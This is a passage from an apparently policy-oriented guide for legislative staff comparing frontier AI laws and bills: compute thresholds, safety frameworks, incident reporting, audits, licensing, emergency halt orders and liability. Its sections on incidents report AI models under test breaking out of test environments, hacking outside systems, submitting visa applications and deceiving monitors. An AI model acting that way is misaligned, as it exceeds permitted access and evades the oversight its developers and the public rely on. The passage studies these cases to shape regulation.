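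| SAFE AI Act | "Frontier" models; no number in the sponsors' announcement | None announced | Outline released November 2026 |

California, New York and Illinois deliberately chose the same thresholds, so a company that has worked out its position in California has mostly done so for the other two states. A brief that proposes a different threshold in a fourth state will have to explain why the difference is worth the extra compliance work. The SAFE AI Act is more open to influence, because its sponsors were still seeking comments on the text when they announced it (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

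### Is computation a good guide to danger?

The case for a compute threshold is practical. Bommasani and colleagues point out that developers can estimate compute before training begins, that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, and that data centre operators may be able to check it. No other trigger has all three advantages. But they conclude that nobody should use a compute threshold alone, because it predicts risk poorly.

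The report by California's advisers names DeepSeek's R1 among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, and V3's main training run used about a thirtieth of the American computation threshold and a third of the European one. Unless the later training was enormous, R1 fell far outside the definition of a frontier model that California enacted six months later.

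Defenders of the threshold can reply that R1 was catching up with earlier, larger models. If new dangers appear first in the largest training runs, a threshold set at that level still gives governments warning, even though it does not cover the cheaper models that follow. This is a fair defence of disclosure duties, which are meant to produce early evidence, but a weak defence of a rule meant to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation, because a cheaper model with the same capability would be just as dangerous.

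Better algorithms widen the gap. If new methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. Companies also keep building larger data centres, so more models cross any fixed threshold. Crowell & Moring's alert puts the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP at a handful in mid-2026, about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Over time, a fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models while covering more models than the regulator can handle.

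A training computation total also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs, even though many models answer better if they reason for longer first. Adding this computation to the total would be awkward because the amount changes with every question. A test based on the company's spending works better, provided that it counts more than training. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes spending on development, security and evaluation but does not mention the cost of serving customers.

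Distillation, the training of a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs, is the hardest case. The smaller model can acquire much of the stronger one's ability with a small fraction of the computation. New York's original act had a separate rule for distilled models whose computation cost more than $5 million (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). The amended act adopted California's definition and dropped that rule. Such a low threshold would have covered many more companies, some of them small, and it is difficult to prove that one model learned from another. But neither state now has a rule that directly addresses distilled models.

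### Repairing the threshold

Bommasani and colleagues suggest using computation as an initial filter. Developers that crossed the threshold would come to the regulator's attention, and whether heavier duties applied would then depend on test results or actual use. The EU Act is somewhat similar, since a provider above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. A filter works well for harmless large models but misses dangerous small ones, because they never reach the second stage. The EU's power to designate models below the threshold is therefore worth copying.

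Another approach attaches duties to the company and covers everything it trains. This would cover a small distilled model from a large developer and would not require a new calculation for each release. The American laws only partly take this approach. Illinois identifies large developers by revenue, but their safety frameworks need to cover only models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the law encourages but does not require them to report incidents involving smaller models. A brief could propose extending mandatory incident reporting to every general-purpose model that a large frontier developer trains. However, company size should not completely replace the compute test. Bommasani and colleagues warn that ordinary measures such as headcount miss small but influential AI developers and include big firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

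Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would combine computation, training cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, and exempt start-ups. Combining measures can make up for the weaknesses of each, but every additional criterion that a developer must meet to be covered also gives it another way to avoid the requirement.

Someone must be able to change the threshold, wherever it is set. California left changes to its legislature, with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by January 2027, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. The European Commission can amend the EU AI Act's threshold without reopening the whole Act. The FRONTIER Act requires a Commerce Department official to review its thresholds at least every two years and to take account of more efficient algorithms, but it allows only increases. Greater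 efficiency is a reason to lower the compute threshold, so the official would have to consider evidence that the bill forbids acting on. The Canary Institute plans to ask for a power to lower that threshold.

A threshold that can only be raised stops an agency from extending its own reach to companies that Congress never meant to regulate. California's legislators evidently had a similar worry about their Attorney General. But such a threshold will miss more models as methods improve. Most of the concern about overreach would be addressed if the agency could move the threshold in either direction but had to give public reasons, a notice period and a chance for the legislature to object.

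### Explaining the choice to a newcomer

An aide who has never met a FLOP does not need the formula. The brief should say what the number measures, why the bill uses it and which companies it catches. With the chip speed assumed earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP is about 29 days' work for 100,000 chips, which is easier to picture than 26 zeros. A suitable paragraph might read:

> This bill applies to companies that train the very largest AI models. It measures size by the number of calculations used in training, because a company can estimate that before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. The threshold is 100 septillion calculations, roughly a month's work for 100,000 high-end chips. A business that only uses such a model has no duties under the bill. Because the number of calculations is a rough guide to danger, the Agency may change the threshold, or add a model that falls below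 it, if it publishes its reasons.

The brief should then name some companies on each side of the threshold, and date the list, because many offices will first ask whether the bill affects a start-up in the member's district. It should also write the threshold in words at least once, because superscripts often disappear when somebody pastes text into an email, turning "10²⁶ operations" into "1026 operations".

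## What disclosure, reporting and audit duties have been proposed or enacted?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require frontier developers to describe how they manage severe risks and to report certain failures to an authority. None of the three states requires official permission before a developer releases a model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules without halting the technology's development. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

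Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, thinks the three state laws were designed as a set. California wrote the transparency rules, New York added an oversight office, and Illinois added an audit requirement.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
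| Incident report due | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside audit or evaluation | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle severe risks | Only under general labour law | Yes, from January 2027 | Under a general EU directive |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

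The last column combines the AI Act and the Code of Practice. The Act states its duties in a few lines, and the Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, details one way to meet them. The Code's safety and security chapter is for models that pose "systemic risk". Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta declined, and xAI signed only that chapter, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

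### What a developer must publish

A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every large frontier developer to publish one and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards applied in response, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight.

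The statute defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

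California's law lets each developer set its own thresholds and decide what to do when a model crosses one. It adds a penalty for breaking promises that used to be voluntary. A developer can still weaken a promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Every frontier developer in California must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. New York requires a report at release from both small and large frontier developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

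Large developers must also assess the risks of using their own models internally and send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A company may choose a different "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. In New York, the company may propose a schedule, but the state's office must agree to it. The public does not see these summaries. Developers may also redact their published documents, citing trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years.

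The EU gives the regulator more information than California does, and the public less. Signatories of the Code send the AI Office a detailed report on each model, including their reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable, and publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. A bill can follow California to let independent researchers check a developer's claims, follow the EU to have an official read the full report, or do both.

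The gap between California's and the EU's rules is wider on information security. California requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, the numbers needed to run a stolen copy, but sets no minimum standard. The AI Act requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Signatories to the Code must specify the types of attackers their defences are meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outside groups.

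### Incident reports and whistleblowers

In California, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. New York keeps the 24-hour rule but shortens the other deadline to 72 hours, according to IRMI, an insurance trade publisher. New York's deadline runs from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred, so it can't wait for its own investigation to finish. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

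The paperwork is slight. California asks for the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Whether an incident qualifies is the harder matter, because SB 53 recognises only four kinds:

- somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
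- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can cover a near miss. The others require that somebody has already come to harm.

The EU's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the type of harm. Under the Code, a signatory must send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Companies that haven't signed the Code must report serious incidents "without undue delay".

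Both state acts let a state office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent if its reporting standards are at least as strict, a provision often overlooked in federal briefs. A developer can then meet its state duty by following the federal standard, but if it chooses this route and falls short, it violates state law. Federal guidance that carries no penalty could therefore become enforceable through state penalties in California or New York.

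Whistleblower protections address incidents that a company fails to report. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a covered employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

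However, the chapter covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who learns the same facts must rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not of dangers that no law yet forbids. The EU directive protects contractors and job applicants as well as staff, but it is also limited to breaches of law.

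### Who checks the developer

Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits are annual, and the requirement begins on January 1, 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

"Independent evaluation" can mean auditing a company's practices or testing its model. An auditor often compares what the company did with what it promised, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass. An evaluator might test the model by trying to get it to plan an attack. Illinois requires an audit. The EU Code asks for independent model testing, unless the model is as safe as one the company has already assessed or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. If a brief asks for "independent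 evaluation" without specifying which kind, the resulting rule may require only the cheaper one.

There is no established licence to audit frontier AI. American auditors of listed companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their work. A legislature could create a similar body for AI auditors or give the job to an existing agency. The obvious federal candidate is the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This raises doubts about whether the centre could approve or reject auditors without political pressure. A clause giving it this task should require it to publish its criteria and give written reasons for each decision.

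If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the developer. Public funding avoids this but depends on the budget; the Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the federal centre at least $84 million a year. A levy on large developers would be easier to sustain. The companies would still pay, but a regulator would assign the auditors, so an auditor could write a harsh report without losing a contract.

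The access an auditor needs depends on what it has to find out. Records and interviews are enough to check whether a company followed its procedures. Testing for dangerous abilities also requires a version of the model without its usual refusals, and checking a claim about alignment may require training data and internal transcripts. "Reasonable access" is therefore too vague unless the bill specifies what the auditor must determine. The published report should indicate which evidence the auditor could not discuss, as METR's November assessment did.

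The White House arranged a voluntary safety accord, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

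The accord set no deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies and the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed to deadlines on December 3, and the White House published them that evening on its Rapid Response 47 account on X. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

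The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will also be in place a month before the standards that they might be expected to check. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding but says the meeting "adds heft" to it. That seems fair, since a company that misses a public deadline will have to explain why. The most useful passage for a brief's author may be the accord's statement that writing the measures into law could eventually make sense. Six companies have signed that statement, and the author can use it to ask a legislator to enact the measures and add the missing terms on choice of auditor, access and publication.

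### A model under test attacks an outside system

Mascellino notes that Anthropic's misconfigured tests reached four organisations' systems, and that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed cases in which models got beyond their test environments. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of these cases, involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, led OpenAI to describe how its autonomous agents had coordinated.

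Suppose a large developer covered by all the laws discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027 that a model it was testing broke into a freight company's server and copied customer records. The developer has signed the EU Code and already sells the model in Europe.

| What happened | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model copied records and nobody came to harm | No report | Probably no report | First report by March 6, if the breach is serious |
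| It also deceived the developer's monitors | Report by March 16, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Report by 9 a.m. on March 4, on the same condition | As above |
| The target was a hospital and a patient suffered injury | Report by March 16, if the developer had lost control | Report by 9 a.m. on March 4, on the same condition | By March 6 for a serious breach; by March 3 if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital |

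The New York column uses California's meaning of "critical safety incident," which probably applies in New York too because the state's final act aligned key definitions with SB 53. In the hospital case, if lives were still in danger, both states would also require a warning to a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on March 2.

The first row describes the type of incident that companies have been disclosing, and California does not require them to report it. The incident falls far short of the $1 billion threshold, no one has died or been injured, and a model that believes it is in a simulation is not deceiving anyone. The second row comes closer to requiring a report. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception would not apply to a test of hacking ability, but lawyers could dispute what "materially increased" means. They would dispute the third row over "loss of control", which SB 53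 does not define. A developer could say that the model did exactly what its testers asked and that only the network settings were wrong.

In the EU, the duty to report depends on the model being on the market. The AI Act excludes research and testing on models before release. The Code's commitments cover a model's whole life, but a developer whose unreleased model caused the same damage could still argue that it did not have to report to the AI Office. Whether the breach counts as serious is also a matter of judgment.

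Neither state act requires the developer to tell the freight company about the break-in. If the stolen records concern people in Europe, the freight company may itself have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about the break-in.

### Paperwork, cost and consequences

Companies usually complain that these duties produce documents rather than safety. SB 53 arguably encourages this because it punishes a developer for breaking its own framework, so a careful lawyer will remove every promise precise enough to break. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law and called the framework's wording ambiguous. Outsiders could make the accusation only because the framework was public and fairly specific,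 and the next version of such a document may be less specific. The best reply is to require minimum content in every framework, such as the test result that would delay a release.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. California's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and its act accepts the model documentation they already produce. If compliance occupied ten people at $400,000 each, it would cost $4 million, or 0.8% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. Small frontier developers are exempt from most of the requirements. Differences between states are a stronger objection, since New York's 72-hour deadline departed from California's 15 days only months after SB 53 took effect. But a company can work to the shorter deadline everywhere, and Crowell & Moring see one recent voluntary framework, written to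 satisfy all three states, as a sign that the industry may be doing so. Audits will cost more, but the amount won't be known until Illinois's audits begin.

The objection that disclosure has no consequences is harder to answer, because a company can publish an alarming assessment and release the model the same day. Fines are also small. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. California and New York fine only large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine. In both states, only the Attorney General can sue for the fines. Compulsory federal testing could be just as weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal under which the federal evaluator could not block a release, and developers could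 go ahead if the evaluator ran out of time.

Official results are also slow to appear. California's incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and its first anonymised summary is due from January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many reports the state has received. New York's first summary is due a year later. The European Commission has only been able to fine model providers since August 2026.

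Disclosure has had effects, though. Anthropic's published risk reports showed outsiders that it had raised its rating of misalignment risk. The accord's language on models that hack other systems came after a series of disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In October a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, and this prompted the task force's first action, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force then warned companies against "delayed notification" and began planning a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

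Yet the state reporting laws can take little credit for this, because on their wording they would probably have required no report of most of these incidents. A brief that asks another state to copy SB 53 should therefore ask for a wider definition as well:

> "Critical safety incident" also means any occasion on which a frontier model, during its developer's own training, testing or internal use, gains access to another person's computer system without that person's permission, whether or not anyone is harmed. The developer shall notify that person within 72 hours of discovering the access.

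Developers will say that this would flood the office with trivial reports, and a model that guesses one password might well trigger a report. Limiting the duty to the developer's own activities excludes the far more numerous cases in which customers misuse a model, and the office could accept minor incidents in a monthly batch. Even so, the statute should define which incidents must be reported. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies had to report.

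## What powers to license, halt or limit AI development have been proposed?

A law that grants the power to stop a model must specify what triggers that power, who decides, how much proof they need and how the developer can appeal. Briefs often argue for the power but leave out these details, which determine whether anyone could use it in time.

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judged that three of them amounted to serious frontier legislation by December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations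 of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic had circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | One Democrat | One Democrat | Two Democrats, one Republican | None; the company circulated it |
| Latest step | Summary released November 19 | Introduced December 3 | Draft text released December 2 | Published by Politico October 16 |
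| Can a developer release a new model? | Yes, unless the government blocks it | Only with approval | Yes, if it meets federal standards and Commerce does not block it | Yes, unless a court blocks it |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Outside evaluators who certify themselves |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive | Mostly overridden |

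All four texts are likely to change. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but the president can still veto what it passes. The revised FRONTIER Act also has less Republican support than the original. Republican Jay Obernolte co-led the July version, which the Foundation for American Innovation says would have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. He has not formally joined the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking.

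### Standards set by the government

The SAFE AI Act would have the government, rather than developers, decide how much risk is acceptable. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had asked the Senate for this change in September. The agency would write safety standards that models would have to meet. A developer could normally challenge a standard in federal court, which would review whether the agency had stayed within its statute and given a reasonable explanation for the standard.

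The July FRONTIER Act stopped short of this. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license the outside verifiers. Unlike standards for models, which govern what a developer may release, these requirements would govern what it must write down. Hashim and colleagues write that the revised bill still contains no binding federal safety standards.

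There is no settled way to measure the risk of loss of control, so an agency could start with precautions that an inspector can check now, such as blocking test environments from the open internet and limiting how many employees can copy a model's weights. Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests would have failed the check on internet access.

Fines alone may not enforce even a good standard. The July bill set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Congresswoman Trahan's office. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would cost it less than 2% of its daily revenue. Some companies would pay that to keep a profitable model on sale. This is the practical argument for a power to withhold or withdraw permission.

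### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, so the agency would not have to wait for a sign of danger. A licensing system also usually puts the burden of proof on the applicant, which matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. For example, tests may be unable to rule out that a model would help a novice build a biological weapon. The developer could not release that model if it had to show that the model was acceptably safe, but could release it if the agency had to show that it was dangerous.

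Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal earlier proposed compulsory testing in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Act would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to an Energy Department programme before putting them on the market. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

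Supporters of approval can point to medicines and airliners, which nobody may sell until a regulator has reviewed the evidence. Opponents reply that a regulator without enough staff will either delay releases or approve them without real scrutiny. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a different federal proposal, observes that a release gate is only as effective as the agency's staff and tools allow, because the agency must keep up with every frontier release. The workload could still be manageable. If five developers each released six covered models a year and one team needed six weeks for each model, the agency would need about four teams. But if every substantial update counted as a new model, it might need several times as many.

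The institute adds that, with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. Schiff favours outsiders, and in September he called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

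An approval clause must also say what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Underfunding the agency is enough to disable the law if a missed deadline counts as approval, but if it counts as refusal, an official can keep a model off the market by doing nothing, without giving a reason. A drafter could allow the agency one extension, with written reasons, and then let the developer ask a court to order the agency to decide, without letting the court make the decision itself.

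Developers who publish their weights may have a constitutional objection to licensing. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export-licensing rules for encryption source code unlawfully restrained speech. The court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing and never replaced it, so the question remains open. The argument is weaker for model weights than for source code, because people don't read weights to learn what the author thinks.

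### The licensing that already happens

The federal government already approves some releases, although no statute provides for this. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that sought access to certain frontier models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. The order expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both until July 1.

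Export law can affect domestic users because giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export. A company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to withdraw a controlled model from everyone.

OpenAI faced a milder restriction on GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it limited the launch to a small group of trusted partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called bad news. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes this as formalising government approval for the release of frontier models.

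Congress did not know what rules the administration was applying. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Congressman Sam Liccardo's office, records a request by two Democrats and two Republicans that the Commerce Department disclose its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent two months later by Senator Gillibrand's office, still asked which agencies and officials made these decisions. The decisions are also difficult to appeal, because the export-control statute exempts most decisions under it from the usual judicial review of agency action, leaving a developer mainly with constitutional claims.

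Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise this practice. An author writing to an office that dislikes regulation can point out that the executive branch has already decided when Americans may use certain models, and that a statute could make it publish its criteria and answer to a court. A sceptic might reply that a licensing agency tends to last, while an improvised practice can end with one administration. That is a real drawback, but a licensing law could carry an expiry date, and the export-control powers will outlast this administration anyway.

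### Orders to halt a model

An emergency order leaves developers free to release models but lets the government intervene when something goes wrong. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act's version as a targeted authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The Commerce Secretary would have this authority almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, the ordinary safety standards would not apply until January 2029.

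The 18-month delay gives an agency the time it needs to hire evaluators and consult on rules, but some duties don't need a rule first. A brief could ask for incident reporting and evaluator access to begin within 90 days, and keep the 18-month delay only for the standards.

An order also works only if the company can carry it out. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned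 a similar measure in September (Stanciuc, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

A shutdown switch at the developer's data centre cannot stop copies that have been stolen or that the developer has published. Using it can also cause harm if hospitals or power companies depend on the model. Throttling is useful in such cases because an official could cut off only the dangerous function or the newest customers.

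American drug law offers a precedent for halting a product before holding a hearing. If the Health Secretary finds that a medicine poses an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary can suspend its approval immediately, and the manufacturer then gets an expedited hearing. A mistaken suspension costs the company some sales, but holding the hearing first would leave the public exposed while lawyers prepared.

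Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can also request measures to reduce risk when an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can accept binding commitments instead. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses a request, and the provider can contest the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

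In Britain, campaigners for stronger powers over AI proposed adding a new clause, NC12, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As the government introduced it in November 2025, the bill brought large data centres under security regulation and let ministers direct regulated organisations when a cyber threat endangered national security, but it did not regulate the training or release of AI models. Amending a bill already before Parliament is faster than waiting for a dedicated one, but the clause has to fit the bill's subject, and backbench clauses seldom pass without government support.

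### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft would also let the government stop a model, but only through a federal court, which the Commerce Department would have to petition with its own detailed case that the model was dangerous. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the risk would have to be imminent and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators.

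Imminence is the hardest part of this test to meet. Evaluators can show that a model is capable of helping with an attack, but they can rarely show that somebody is about to carry one out. Probability can also be an obstacle, depending on how a court reads "risk". If a model has a one-in-ten chance of enabling an attack that kills 5,000 people, the expected loss is 500 lives, ten times the bill's threshold. But a judge who required the attack to be more likely than not would refuse the order.

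Safety advocates criticised the draft on several grounds. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it would require the court to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. Courts normally weigh both before granting an injunction, so a judge might take the omission as deliberate. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators who need no licence to compete by offering cheaper, less demanding audits.

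The draft would also have overridden state frontier laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. Under the draft, Commerce could never have set standards for evaluators or models, so any stronger rule would have needed another act of Congress. Hashim does credit the draft with improving on the July FRONTIER Act, including through its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

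Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints. In November Anthropic's chief executive published principles for AI legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay also linked the risk of losing control of a model to whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

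Hashim attributes the draft to a company that a capricious executive branch had targeted and that now wanted to protect itself. After June, Anthropic's fear was reasonable. An official who can stop any model on his own judgment can also punish a company for its politics. But judicial control need not come before the order. A clause could let the government act first and require it to justify itself soon afterwards:

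> If the Secretary finds, for reasons stated in writing, that a frontier model poses a serious and immediate danger to life, the Secretary may order the developer to limit or suspend the model's use, including use inside the company. The order expires after 14 days unless a federal court extends it. The court shall extend it if the Secretary shows reasonable grounds for the finding, and shall weigh the harm of stopping the model against the harm of leaving it in use.

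A federal court's temporary restraining order can usually last up to fourteen days. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than "more likely than not", so the one-in-ten case above could meet it. A developer would object that two weeks off the market could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, and a drafter might offer compensation if the court finds that the order was issued in bad faith.

### Making developers pay for harm

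Liability lets the developer decide whether to release a model, but makes the developer pay if the model harms someone. A court decides the case after the harm has occurred, usually on the balance of probabilities, and either side can appeal. Under general negligence law, the injured person must normally show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, but most of the evidence is in the developer's own records.

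The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would give a more direct claim to the freight company in the earlier example, whose records a model copied during a test. The word "unintended" needs a careful definition, because a customer who tells a model to break in intends the result even if the developer doesn't. A definition such as "an action that neither the developer nor the user requested" would exclude ordinary misuse, which a sponsor could cover separately.

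A September draft from Senate negotiators would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, created a power to block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House Democrat later proposed a draft to make suing developers easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability the hardest part of a frontier regime to define, and criticises the federal proposal it reviewed for stating liability as a single principle without a workable standard.

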